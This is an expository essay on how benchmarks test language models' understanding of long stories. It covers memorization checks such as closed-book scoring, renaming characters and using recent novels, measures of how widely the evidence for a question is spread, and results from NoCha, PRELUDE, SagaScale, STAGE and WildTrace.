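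Longer excerpts revealed more memorization. When the context grew from 50 to 800 tokens, the share of *Beloved* that Llama could reproduce rose to nearly 80 percent. Reading tests also give models long stretches of text, so they may trigger memories that a short probe misses.

Exact wording is a strict standard, since a model can know how a novel ends without being able to quote a sentence of it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a looser measure that counts matching runs of as few as five words. A model could easily write a run such as "two cups on the table" without having seen the book.

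In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise a book in translation. They gave models short passages from 20 English novels and asked them to name the book and its author, fill in a character's name, or continue the passage. The passages came in the original English, in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, and in new machine translations into six languages for which the team found no published translation, including Sesotho and Tahitian. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

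| Version of the passage | Named the book and author | Filled in the missing name |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translation | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translation | 69.4% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o can't have memorised the wording of the new translations, so it must have recognised the books by their content and names. Translating a famous story therefore doesn't stop a model from recognising it. But recognising a book is easier than recalling its details, and GPT-4o usually failed to supply the missing name. A test maker can only find out whether a model knows the answers to particular questions by asking it those questions.

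### Running the questions closed-book

In a closed-book test, the model gets the questions and usually the title, but not the story. Suppose it answers 80 percent of the questions with the story and 44 percent without it. Out of every 100 questions, there are 56 that it couldn't answer alone, and the story raised the number of correct answers by 36. The story therefore helped on 64 percent of the remaining questions:

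(80 − 44) / (100 − 44) = 36/56 = 0.64

This is the correction for guessing, with the closed-book score in place of chance. It assumes that the model, when given the story, still gets right all 44 questions it answered correctly without it. But the model might now get some of those wrong, for example if it finds the wrong scene. If it got four wrong, the story must have helped on 40 other questions to bring the total to 80, and the share would be 40/56, or 71 percent. Comparing the two runs question by question gives the true share.

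*NS-ST-GraphRAG* (Lin, 2026) gives a real example of how fragile such figures can be. The first version of its benchmark has 104 questions about *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 44.1 percent closed-book and 91.5 percent when given the chapters needed to answer. By the formula, the chapters helped on 85 percent of the questions it missed closed-book.

However, the model judge often failed to return a verdict. The closed-book score of 44.1 percent is 26 correct out of 59 judged answers, and the 91.5 percent with the chapters is 65 out of 71. If all the unjudged answers were wrong, the scores would be 25.0 and 62.5 percent, and the chapters would have helped on 50 percent of the questions the model got wrong without them. If all the unjudged closed-book answers were right, that score would be 68 percent. The 44.1 percent is therefore a poor estimate of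 how much of the novel the model knew.

A second set of 120 questions gave a firmer result because the judge returned a verdict on 113 of the closed-book answers. It accepted 27.4 percent of them. On the 112 questions where the judge returned a verdict for both runs, the model answered 31 correctly without the text and 96 correctly with passages retrieved by Lin's system. If the 96 include all 31, the passages helped on 65 of the other 81 questions, or 80 percent.

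The closed-book scores also varied by type of question. DeepSeek answered 41 percent of the general questions, 23 percent of those tied to a place and 19 percent of those tied to a time. With the retrieved passages, it answered 80, 85 and 93 percent. The passages added about 39 points on the general questions but about 75 on those tied to a time. Overall scores don't show this difference, so test makers should report closed-book scores for each type of question.

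A model can answer a closed-book question correctly without remembering the story. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) used criminal, medical and financial case files that a program invented and a language model wrote up, so no model could have seen them before. For 190 of the 1,604 questions (11.8 percent), at least two of three models still answered correctly without the files. They must have guessed or used general knowledge. To estimate how much of a closed-book score comes from memory, a test maker could write similar questions about an unpublished story and subtract the closed-book score on those.

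### SagaScale: keeping only what models don't know

The next step is to remove the questions that models answered closed-book. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) did this on a large scale, using 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. Each had to be a long, unified work, usually over 100,000 tokens, with an informative article on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike.

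The articles let a model write questions about a whole novel without reading all of it:

1. A language model went through each article and discarded sections about matters outside the story, such as reviews and film adaptations.
2. It broke each remaining section into short summaries, and a search program found the three most relevant passages in the novel for each summary.
3. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, read the section together with these passages and wrote questions that required combining several pieces of information. Each answer had to be a number, a name or a short phrase.

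This produced 11,584 questions, which went through three filters. First, a version of GPT-4o with web search checked each answer, and the team kept only the questions whose answers it could confirm. Next, they searched Google for the keywords of each question and dropped questions with very few results compared with the most popular question about the same novel. Finally, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to answer the questions closed-book, and the team removed any question that at least one of them got right. This left 1,124 questions, or 9.7 percent. Most of the removed questions were dropped by the closed-book filter.

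The team then checked 100 of these questions by hand. All were answerable from the novel, and 95 were free of errors. They also ran the full set closed-book with 12 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 11.7 percent.

They also compared three ways of giving the models the text: a single search that returned three passages, repeated searches that the model directed itself, and the full novel. A model judge graded the answers and agreed closely with human grades on a sample of 100 (kappa 0.92). The table shows the percentage scores of four models from 2025 that could take in up to a million tokens, enough for every novel in the set.

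| Model | Closed-book | Single search | Repeated searches | Full novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 5.2 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

Three of the four models did much better with the full novel than with either kind of search. Gemini 2.5 Pro was equally accurate on short and long novels, while the other three did worse as the novels got longer. By the formula above, the full text helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on 77 percent of the questions it couldn't answer alone.

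The other models could take in at most 200,000 tokens, and Du's team counted a novel that didn't fit as a failure. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4 therefore scored only 13.9 percent in the full-novel setting, compared with 64.8 percent with repeated searches. On the novels that did fit, it scored 74.3 percent with the full text and again 64.8 percent with repeated searches. On its own set of shorter novels, o1 scored lower with the full text (51.7 percent) than with repeated searches (64.4 percent), but 31 percent of its full-text answers were in the wrong format, so its full-text score is a poor measure of how well it read.

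Models from late 2026 would probably score higher with the full novel. They might also score higher closed-book, because the questions and answers are now online.

### What the filter may remove

Models know the main events of a novel best, because every summary mentions them. A filter that removes whatever models know could therefore leave mostly minor details. One of the paper's sample questions asks what lets Toad escape after he confesses to an engine driver, and the answer is that the train goes through a tunnel. People who have read *The Wind in the Willows* usually remember that Toad escaped from prison dressed as a washerwoman, but many will have forgotten the tunnel. (The paper attributes this question to *Oliver Twist*. If the benchmark makes the same mistake, models may have failed the question closed-book because they were thinking of the wrong novel.)

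SagaScale is partly protected against trivia because its questions started from encyclopedia articles, which concentrate on the main plot, and its popularity filter dropped obscure ones, such as one about which direction to take between two places in a fantasy novel. But that filter kept a question about how many children Dr. Holmes has in *Mrs. Dalloway*, which is not central to the story. The popularity filter also works against the closed-book filter, because it favours topics that people write about online, and the closed-book filter removes what models have learned from such writing.

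Du's team report that the final questions are spread well across types such as character, reason and location. They don't give the mix before filtering, so readers can't tell how the filter changed it. The types also don't separate major events, such as a murder, from minor ones, such as an errand.

Lin's second set allows a rough estimate of the effect. Of the 113 questions with a closed-book verdict, 39 were general and 43 were tied to a time. Removing the 31 that DeepSeek got right would leave 23 general questions and 35 tied to a time. The general share would fall from 35 to 28 percent, and the share tied to a time would rise from 38 to 43 percent. This shift is modest, but the filter here uses one model and removes only about a quarter of the questions. SagaScale used four models and lost about 90 percent of its questions, mostly to this filter, so the shift could be much larger.

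The filter also missed some questions. The four models that did the filtering should have scored zero on the remaining questions, but they scored between 4.0 and 10.4 percent with the same instructions. Their answers or the judge's verdicts must have varied between runs. A question that a model answers correctly half the time has a 50 percent chance of surviving one run but only a 12.5 percent chance of surviving three, so the filter is worth running several times.

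Removing a question after one correct answer suits SagaScale, whose free-form answers are hard to guess, but it would discard many sound multiple-choice questions. If four models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68 percent of the time. Moharir's team required two correct answers out of three, which random guessing would produce only 16 percent of the time.

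A test maker could have readers mark the questions about central plot points before filtering, then write new questions on the same events to replace any that the filter removes. The test maker could also keep every question but report separate scores for those that models could and couldn't answer closed-book. If the filter would remove nearly every question, the story is probably too famous for the test.

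### Replacing the names

Test makers can also try to stop a model from recognising a story by changing its names. *Few-Shot Character Understanding in Movies as an Assessment to Meta-Learning of Theory-of-Mind* (2022) replaced the names in film scripts with common ones, such as James and Mary, and in some tests removed the film titles too. STAGE also uses screenplays with changed names.

The replacements have to be consistent. For texts about Harry Potter, *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) used 83 rules to replace the names of people, places and other things, starting with the longest names. Replacing "Hermione" before "Hermione Granger" would leave a stray "Granger". Some of its texts came in five versions, each with its own set of names, so Harry is Alex Ryden throughout one and Marcus Cole throughout another.

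Renaming a story's characters can change a model's score substantially. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on scenes from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, in which characters hide insults in polite remarks. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days, although everyone knows that the emperor has hardly visited her. Kang's team renamed the characters in 508 items but kept the dialogue and relationships the same. Qwen3.8-Max's score fell from 67.9 percent to an average of 58.2 percent across two sets of new names.

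The drop suggests that Qwen had been using what it knew about the characters from outside the scenes. The new names don't seem to have made the scenes harder to follow, since a much smaller model that the team had trained on items from the same drama scored about the same with the new names (64.1 percent) as with the old ones (63.4 percent). That model's training had covered the same cast, however, so it may also have used knowledge from outside the scenes.

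Some of the 58.2 percent may also come from memory, because changing the names doesn't hide a distinctive plot. Suppose Alex Ryden, an orphan with a scar on his forehead, sleeps in a cupboard under the stairs until a giant tells him he is a wizard. A model that recognises this combination of details can work out that Alex is Harry Potter and answer questions about him from memory.

*Beyond Math* (2024) separates two ways a model might identify an unnamed character: recalling the exact words, or matching relationships, key events and personality traits to a character it knows. Renaming characters interferes with recall but leaves the clues for matching in place. In OWL, hiding the character's name cut the average share of English passages that models could identify from 63.8 to 33.6 percent. Models still recognised a third of the passages even though these averaged only about 65 tokens, and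 a full chapter contains many more clues.

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that summarising a story and replacing its names can largely solve the problem. This may work for little-known books with conventional plots, which a model would struggle to tell apart, but it seems unlikely to work for *Harry Potter*.

A closed-book test, which asks questions without supplying the story, can give false reassurance when the characters have been renamed. A model asked where Alex Ryden sleeps fails because it can't identify the character from the new name. Once it is given the renamed text, it may identify the book and answer from memory. The test maker should therefore also give the model the renamed text and ask which book it comes from.

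Changing what happens in the story is a stronger check. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tried this on nine models, using riddles. Models did better on original riddles that they had memorised, but worse on the altered versions, where the remembered answer was wrong. In the goat story, Ilse could drop the key in the river, and a model that relied on memory would still answer that Jon had taken it. But then Jon couldn't find the key in the coat at dusk, so the ending would have to change too. In a novel, one such change could require corrections in dozens of scenes.

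### Using stories newer than the model

A story written after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data, which is why NoCha uses recent novels. The models tested in OWL had close to zero accuracy on books from 2024, which agrees with what Cooper's team found for books from 2025.

As with news articles, using a newly published novel protects the test only until the next model is trained. Even a new novel may be familiar to the model if it appeared online in instalments years earlier, or if it is a sequel whose characters the model already knows. A model with web search can also look up a plot it never saw in training, so the test maker has to turn search off.

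*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of how models play characters in simulated stories, checked each story directly with five tests on each of its six models:

- **Opening:** can the model identify the work from its first 300 words?
- **Name:** can it fill in a character's name missing from a 50-word passage?
- **Continuation:** can it give the exact words that follow a 60-word excerpt?
- **Ending:** can it predict the ending from the title and a synopsis of the setup?
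- **Title:** does it know the story when given the title, author and place of publication?

A story stayed in the set only if none of the tests showed that a model remembered it. The researchers also reviewed every suspicious result by hand and found that all were false alarms. For example, some names were easy to guess, and some scripts repeated the same heading in every scene.

*ANIMASK* kept scripts with predictable endings because a model can guess a conventional ending without having seen the story. This makes sense for detecting memory, but a reading test should still drop questions about such endings, because the model can answer them without reading the story.

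## Writing questions that need the whole story

A question can pass every check for memorization and still need only one paragraph of the book. If a novel mentions in chapter 30 that a doctor has two children, a question about how many children he has is local, because a reader who finds that passage needs nothing else. A longer book only makes the passage harder to find.

Hicke and colleagues recommend novels for testing how models handle long inputs, because novels are among the longest coherent texts that people routinely read. Many such tests use a simpler task, the "needle in a haystack", in which the test maker hides an unrelated sentence in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) compared published results on this task with results on NoCha, their benchmark of claims about novels. GPT-4 Turbo found the needle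 every time in texts of 128,000 tokens but scored 40.2 percent on NoCha. Command R, an open-weight model, found 98 percent of the needles but did worse than chance on NoCha.

Extra text can also lower scores on questions that don't need it, so a low score on a long book doesn't prove that the questions need the whole book. Karpinska's team tested claims about individual stories in four short-story collections, giving the model either the relevant story (about 21,000 tokens) or the whole collection (about 129,000). Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, although the claims and the evidence were the same.

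### Measuring how far apart the evidence is

A better check is for the question writer to record every passage that a reader needs to answer each question, along with its position in the text. The writer then removes the passages one at a time to see whether the answer still follows from the rest. If it does, that passage wasn't necessary. The distance from the first necessary passage to the last shows how widely the evidence is spread.

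*WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied such checks to questions about long texts, including novels and reports on industrial accidents, and kept 481 of 3,506 candidates (13.7 percent). Models could answer 38 percent of the candidates without the text, and many others needed only one clue.

One of the remaining questions, about a literary text of roughly 950,000 tokens, requires comparing two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. In the first, Jack Tanerton goes to sea, apparently defying a letter that forbids it, but his aunt has burned the letter. In the second, Mamie Lee comes home with a child and no proof that she is married, until her husband returns with the certificate and explains his silence. The evidence for Jack's episode is 9.2 to 9.3 percent of the way through the text, and that for Mamie's is 80.2 to 81.6 percent of the way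 through.

The evidence spans 72 percent of the text. But Jack's two passages are only about 1,000 tokens apart and Mamie's three are within about 13,000, so a reader could work out each half from a short stretch and then compare the two. Jon's repair of the window is different, because a reader who has forgotten the coat will misunderstand it. A list of passages helps a test maker tell these cases apart, which a single figure for the spread can't do.

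Question writers tend to ask about short stretches of a story unless something makes them look further. In a pilot on five film scripts for *STAGE* (2026), the evidence for a question spanned 9.2 percent of the script on average. The span rose to 46.5 percent when the questions were written using a map of the film's storylines.

### Can one passage do the job?

The other check is to see whether a model does as well with one passage as with many. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PRELUDE*, did this with about 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. A search program looked for relevant passages using both the question and its reference answer, so that poor searching would matter less. GPT-4o answered once from the top 20 passages and once from the single passage it considered most useful. The share of the gain over guessing that depends on having more than one passage is:

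share = (score with 20 passages − score with 1) / (score with 20 passages − chance)

The table adds GPT-4o's closed-book scores. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Chance | Closed-book | 1 passage | 20 passages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, multiple choice | 25.0 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 2% |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 32.9 | 35.9 | 10% |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 73.3 | 37% |
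| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 67% |
| NoCha, public part | 50.0 | 80.2 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 69% |

The ∞Bench novels are longer than the detective novels, averaging 228,000 tokens compared with 97,000, but questions about them don't draw on more of the text. The other 19 passages are almost no help in answering those questions.

The closed-book scores make the exact shares hard to trust. GPT-4o answered most of the ∞Bench questions correctly without the text, so passages could add little. On NarrativeQA and the public part of NoCha, it scored no higher with 20 passages than with none. Replacing chance with the closed-book score in the formula raises DetectiveQA's share from 37 to 79 percent. PRELUDE's 67 percent rests on a six-point difference across about 100 questions, which could easily be luck. The method is sound, but it needs several hundred questions about stories that weren't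 in the model's training data.

A question can also draw on distant chapters and still be easy if it concerns the main plot. Yu's team compared original passages with passage summaries of the same total length. GPT-4o did slightly better with the summaries on NarrativeQA (27.1 percent versus 23.9) and on the public part of NoCha (73.8 versus 68.3). A test maker who wants readers to notice details as well as connect them should run this comparison too.

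### NoCha: two claims, one point

For NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues asked 23 readers to write about novels they had already read. The readers wrote a true claim about a book and then a false one about the same event or character, so that anyone who could verify the first should be able to reject the second. In about 30 percent of the pairs, a model wrote one of the two claims. The 1,001 pairs cost $3,330 to produce and cover 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens. Of these books, 63 were published in 2023 or 2024.

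The model reads the book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. Suppose that a model ignores the book and calls any claim true with probability t. It will be right about the true claim with probability t and about the false one with probability 1 − t, so its chance of getting the pair right is:

P(pair) = t(1 − t)

A model that guesses by coin toss (t = 0.5) gets 25 percent of the pairs right. Any preference for one answer lowers this score. A model that guesses "true" 80 percent of the time gets 16 percent of the pairs right, and one that always says "true" gets none, although it judges half of the individual claims correctly. In one set-up, the small model Gemma-10M correctly judged 77.5 percent of the true claims but only 18.7 percent of the false ones, and got 7.5 percent of the pairs right.

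The rule also catches some lucky answers. One pair on the NoCha website is about a fantasy novel in which an expert called Nusis examines a "reagents key" found in a wooden chest. The true claim is that she can't work out what kind of portal it opens, and the false one is that she can. The key is really a cure for a poison and opens no portal. One model rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key had not come from the chest. It correctly rejected the false claim without raising that objection, so it plainly hadn't kept track of the key.

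Other readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with 148 of the labels, or 97.4 percent. That score is for single claims, but the models were scored on pairs. If the 152 claims made up 76 pairs, the readers got at least 72 pairs right, or about 95 percent. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8 percent of pairs right, and no open-weight model beat chance.

Some pairs in NoCha don't need the whole story, either. Readers classified 121 pairs by the evidence they required, and the table shows models' scores on each kind. The first column of scores is the average for the commercial models when given the full book. The other columns are GPT-4o's scores when given excerpts of about 285 words, found by keyword search.

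| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Full book | 5 excerpts | 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

Slightly more than half of these pairs have local scope. Given five excerpts, GPT-4o scored at chance on the global pairs, as expected if they need the whole book. But it also scored at chance on the pairs that need one longer passage, probably because the search missed that passage or returned only part of it. Failure with a few retrieved passages therefore doesn't prove that an item is global, which is why Yu's team gave their search program the reference answer. The first row covers only about 15 pairs, so its percentages are rough.

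Models also did better on historical novels (56.4 percent) than on contemporary ones (46.8) or on fantasy and science fiction (38.8). Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on real-world knowledge for historical and contemporary novels, but must learn the rules of an invented world from the book.

Even when models answered correctly, their explanations were often wrong. For seven books they had read, members of the team checked the explanations for claims that the models had judged correctly. About 17 percent of Claude 3 Opus's explanations were wrong, 22 percent of GPT-4o's and 66 percent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

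### PRELUDE: does this past fit this book?

Yu's team wanted questions that no study guide would answer, so they used invented backstories for minor characters. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the backstories, and four people who had read the books several times judged whether each was consistent with the novel. The benchmark has 795 backstories for characters from 13 books. The reader has to work out what a new fact would imply, whereas in plot-hole detection the contradiction is already inside the story.

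For the goat story, a backstory might be that Ilse had always kept a spare key under the barn step. No sentence mentions a spare key or a step, but the backstory doesn't fit, because she would hardly have broken the window if she'd had a spare key.

| Label | What it means | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, local | One detail in the book rules it out | 94 |
| Contradiction, global | It makes the plot or a motive unreasonable, or clashes with the book's style | 267 |
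| Consistent, core | It fills an important gap | 270 |
| Consistent, irrelevant | It fits but hardly matters to the plot | 164 |

In one example of a local contradiction, a backstory has Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, born in London, but the novel gives his birthplace as Cambridge. In an example of a global contradiction, a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learns magic that makes his army march faster, but the novel is largely realistic and no general in it uses magic.

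Yu and colleagues report that 88 percent of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. That is exactly the share left after subtracting the 94 local contradictions, so it apparently includes every consistent backstory. Including them is partly fair, because a reader must check the whole book to be sure that nothing contradicts a backstory, but a model can label a backstory consistent without checking anything. Among the contradictions, where the reader has to find conflicting evidence, 74 percent are global. Some of those, such as the magic, may be obvious to anyone who has read a few chapters.

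Three people who hadn't taken part in the annotation judged 100 items from books they knew. They averaged 82 percent, and their reasoning was sound on 79 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best model result on these items, 68.7 percent, but in its best run its reasoning was sound on only 43 percent. OpenAI's Deep Research, which could search the web, scored 63 percent, with sound reasoning on 51 percent.

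Gemini scored its 68.7 percent without the book, and fell to 63.3 percent when given 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages. Models given passages often rejected backstories over minor or debatable inconsistencies. Yu's team never gave the models a complete novel, so PRELUDE's results show what models could do in 2025 from memory or from a small part of a book. A model that reads the whole novel might do much better.

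The human score is also well short of 100, partly because people forget things and partly because they disagree about what is plausible in a story. In one case, a backstory would make a monk about 120 years old when he appears in a martial-arts novel. Several characters in the book are healthy fighters over 100, and the annotators couldn't agree on whether 120 was too old.

### The same story at different lengths

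The next two benchmarks vary how much text the model gets. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long, Didn’t Model*, or TLDM, used 40 novels from Project Gutenberg, ten in each of four length groups from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. For each novel, a model had to do three things:

- summarise the story in one sentence per chapter;
- give the last known location of every character;
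- estimate how much time passes in the story.

The instructions covered the first 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the chapters. The model might get the whole novel, only the chapters in question, the chapters in random order, or just the title and author.

Asking for a character's last known location is a clever choice because the answer depends on the whole story. If a character leaves in chapter 3 and never returns, the answer is in chapter 3, but the reader has to know that she doesn't move again in later chapters. In the goat story, Jon is on the way to the ferry after two sentences, but by the end he is back at the farm mending the window.

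Paying people to annotate 40 novels would have been expensive, so the 2025 preprint compares each model with itself. The model first did the tasks one chapter at a time. The team then combined these results and scored, from 0 to 1, how similar they were to the model's response to the whole novel. The score measures consistency, so a model that misunderstood a character in the same way both times would score well. There is no human score for comparison.

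The paper's main finding is that none of seven models from early 2025 remained stable beyond 64,000 tokens, but the results vary a lot by task. GPT-4.1 was stable on summaries, scoring 0.80 for the shortest novels and 0.82 for the longest. Its scores for locations were 0.17 and 0.09. Length can't be the main problem there, because the score was low even for short novels, and the combined chapter-by-chapter answers may have been a poor reference. Gemma 3 27B's summary scores fell sharply, from 0.72 for the shortest novels to 0.16 for those of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

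When models were given only the title and author, their scores fell by about a third for summaries and to nearly zero for locations, but hardly changed for elapsed time. Shuffling the chapters also had no consistent effect on the time estimates. Apparently a model can guess how long a novel's story lasts without reading it, so estimating elapsed time adds little as a test of global reading. Models did better on the early chapters when the later ones were missing, evidently because they had trouble ignoring what came afterwards.

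Fiction.liveBench uses stories from Fiction.live, a site where people share their own stories. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 36 questions on 30 stories, and its makers cut each story to several lengths while keeping the key details. The questions involve the order of events, what characters think and what the text only implies. Because the questions stay the same, a difference in scores between lengths reflects the added text.

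Each question, though, is designed to be answerable from the shortest version. The rest of the story spreads the evidence out and makes it harder to find, but isn't needed for the answer. Fiction.liveBench therefore measures how well a model handles length more than whether it understands a whole plot. With 36 questions, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, so small dips in a model's curve mean little.

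### STAGE: a true answer at the wrong time

Global questions are usually asked as if the story were over, but what a character knows or wants changes during it. The story doesn't say whether Jon borrowed the coat without telling Ilse, but suppose he did.

| Time | Where the key is | What Ilse knows | What Jon knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Jon leaves | In Ilse's coat | She put it there | Nothing about the key |
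| Noon | In the coat, with Jon | She doesn't have it | Nothing about the key |
| Dusk | In the coat, with Jon | The story doesn't say | He has had it all along |

"In the coat, with Jon" correctly answers "Where is the key at noon?" but not "Where does Ilse think the key is at noon?", because Ilse doesn't know where it is then. Similarly, Jon's guilt explains why he mends the window, but he can't feel guilty at noon about a key he doesn't know he has. A model given the whole story may wrongly answer that Ilse knows where the key is at noon, or that Jon already feels guilty then.

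STAGE tests this with 151 film scripts, 109 in English and 42 in Chinese, which average about 30,000 words. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted the events and linked them into storylines. For each recurring character, it recorded goals, knowledge, relationships, identity and constraints at successive points in the script. It also noted whether the character witnessed an event, heard about it, inferred it or didn't know of it. Seven of the researchers, with experience in screenwriting, directing or story consulting, reviewed the results. They checked all the questions for the second task below, but only samples for the other two.

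1. **Tracking:** the model updates a character's state at 2,925 checkpoints, using the character's previous state and what has happened since.
2. **Questions across scenes:** the model answers 5,010 questions about causes, motives, timing and changes, using retrieved scenes.
3. **Role-playing:** the model answers as the character would at a particular point, without using anything the character doesn't know yet.

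The table gives results for three commercial models from 2026 and a small open-weight model for comparison. In the tracking task, each model received either the correct previous state or its own earlier answer.

| Model | State covered, correct previous state | State covered, own previous answer | Questions across scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5% | 72.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.2% | 65.4% | 61.6% |
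| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1% | 55.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.2% | 36.5% | 42.4% |

The models' tracking errors were mostly omissions. Only about 0.4 percent of the statements GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about a character's current state contradicted the script. When a model worked from its own previous answers, earlier omissions carried over, and the small model's score fell by almost 12 points.

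The three commercial models scored almost the same on questions that span several scenes, but the retrieval system made a big difference. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 percent with the best system and 35.6 percent with the worst. Even when the models had all the necessary scenes, they got 27 to 30 percent of the questions wrong, including more than half of those about timing. A 30,000-word script easily fits into these models' input, so giving them the complete script would be a fairer test of reading.

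In the role-playing task, GPT-5.5 scored between 4.8 and 5 out of 5 for staying within what the character knows. However, the model received only memories that the character already had at that point, so it didn't have to keep the ending out of its answer unless it remembered the film from training. A harder version would supply the whole script and then ask what Ilse would say at noon.

Each script also has a version with different names but the same scenes and events. Changing the names had small and uncertain effects on accuracy for questions that span scenes, and no reliable effect on tracking. As with renamed novels, a model might still recognise the plot. Accuracy fell by 42 to 52 points when models answered without the script, which is stronger evidence against their answering from memory.

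DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judges the responses. On a sample of 1,000, its verdicts matched the human consensus 90.3 percent of the time, close to the 91.7 percent agreement between two people. Agreement was 93.0 percent on the questions across scenes and 85.8 percent on role-playing. One weakness is that the same model helped to create the reference answers. If it introduced an error that the reviewers missed, it would later mark correct answers wrong. The risk is greatest in tracking and role-playing, where the reviewers checked only samples.

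### Scenes as the unit of evidence

The result of the one-passage check depends on what counts as a passage. If a passage is a whole chapter, it may contain three scenes set weeks apart, and a question that connects them will look local. If passages have a fixed word count, a break may split a scene and make a simple question look global.

*Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) instead uses scenes, which it defines as continuous stretches of text with roughly the same time, place and focus. By this definition, the goat story has about four scenes: the locking of the barn, Jon's departure, the flood and Jon's return. A language model divides each chapter into scenes and gives each scene a title, a synopsis and a note on its significance. It then arranges the scenes under storylines in a tree, with the broadest themes at the top. It can build the tree from the top, by dividing themes into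 smaller storylines, or from the bottom, by grouping scenes.

To answer a question, a model first gets the 20 scenes that best match the question. It then looks at the tree and either answers or picks a storyline, whose title becomes the next search query. It can do this up to ten times. For "Why did Jon mend the window?", the first search might find only the repair, but a storyline called "The missing key" would lead back to the coat.

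Ou and Lapata tested the method with two Qwen3 models on DetectiveQA, NovelQA and LiteraryQA. It did better than reading as much of the book as would fit and than systems that work through a book in arbitrary chunks. Scenes worked better than chapters or generic segments. The advantage remained when every method could retrieve the same amount of text, which matters because ten searches of 20 scenes could return most of a short novel.

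This is a good reason for test makers to record which scene each piece of evidence comes from, and to report the spread as the number of scenes between the first and last pieces. A language model sets the scene boundaries, so someone should check a sample of them before relying on the counts.

### The newest results and the human scores

The WildTrace results, from July 2026, are the most useful for judging current models because each model received the complete text. Three model judges gave partial credit for each required fact or connection. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 72.6 and GPT-5.5 71.0. The margins of error are nearly three points, so the order of second and third place is uncertain. Most of the 18 models did best on the shortest texts, though the leading models' scores fell only gradually as the texts got longer.

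Scores also varied with the type of connection. The models averaged 70 percent on questions that combine several conditions, such as "Who borrowed a coat, left for the ferry and mended a window?" They averaged 61 percent on comparisons and 49 percent on questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as what Ilse would have done if Jon had left the coat at home. On the question about Jack and Mamie, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7 percent. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 36.7 percent because its answer described both episodes as the same general misunderstanding and did not distinguish burned letters from a missing certificate.

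These scores leave room for improvement, but they don't show that people read better than models, since a human reader might also omit one of the required points and lose a quarter of the marks. STAGE's main results don't include a human score either. PRELUDE and NoCha do include one, and people did clearly better than the models on both, but the models tested date from 2025 for PRELUDE and 2024 for NoCha. Yu and colleagues considered the public part of NoCha largely solved in 2025, though it consists of claims about classics that models know well.

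It is therefore unclear whether any of these tests still separates the best models of late 2026 from human readers. NoCha's design is the best suited to finding out, because people get almost everything right and most of the pairs have never been published. A new round would need to use novels from late 2026, give every model the complete book, and include only pairs for which readers have found evidence spread across several scenes.

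## Counting which story elements benchmarks cover

Anyone planning a new story benchmark will want to know which story elements the existing ones neglect. A coverage audit is a systematic way to find out:

1. Write down the story elements, with a rule for deciding whether an item tests each one.
2. Decide which datasets to include.
3. Read a sample of items from every dataset and record the elements they test. Two people should do this separately and compare notes.
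4. Cross-tabulate the elements with something else, such as task format.
5. Reverse the doubtful decisions one at a time and see which conclusions change.

Some of the most striking results no longer hold after the fifth step, even though the table looks finished after the fourth.

### The 22 entries of 2022

In their survey, Sang and colleagues list 24 datasets in a table of 22 entries (two entries each combine a pair) and tick the story elements that each entry tests. Here are the ticks by task format.

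| Task format | Entries | Events | Characters | Setting | Functional structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloze or word prediction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question answering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Summary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

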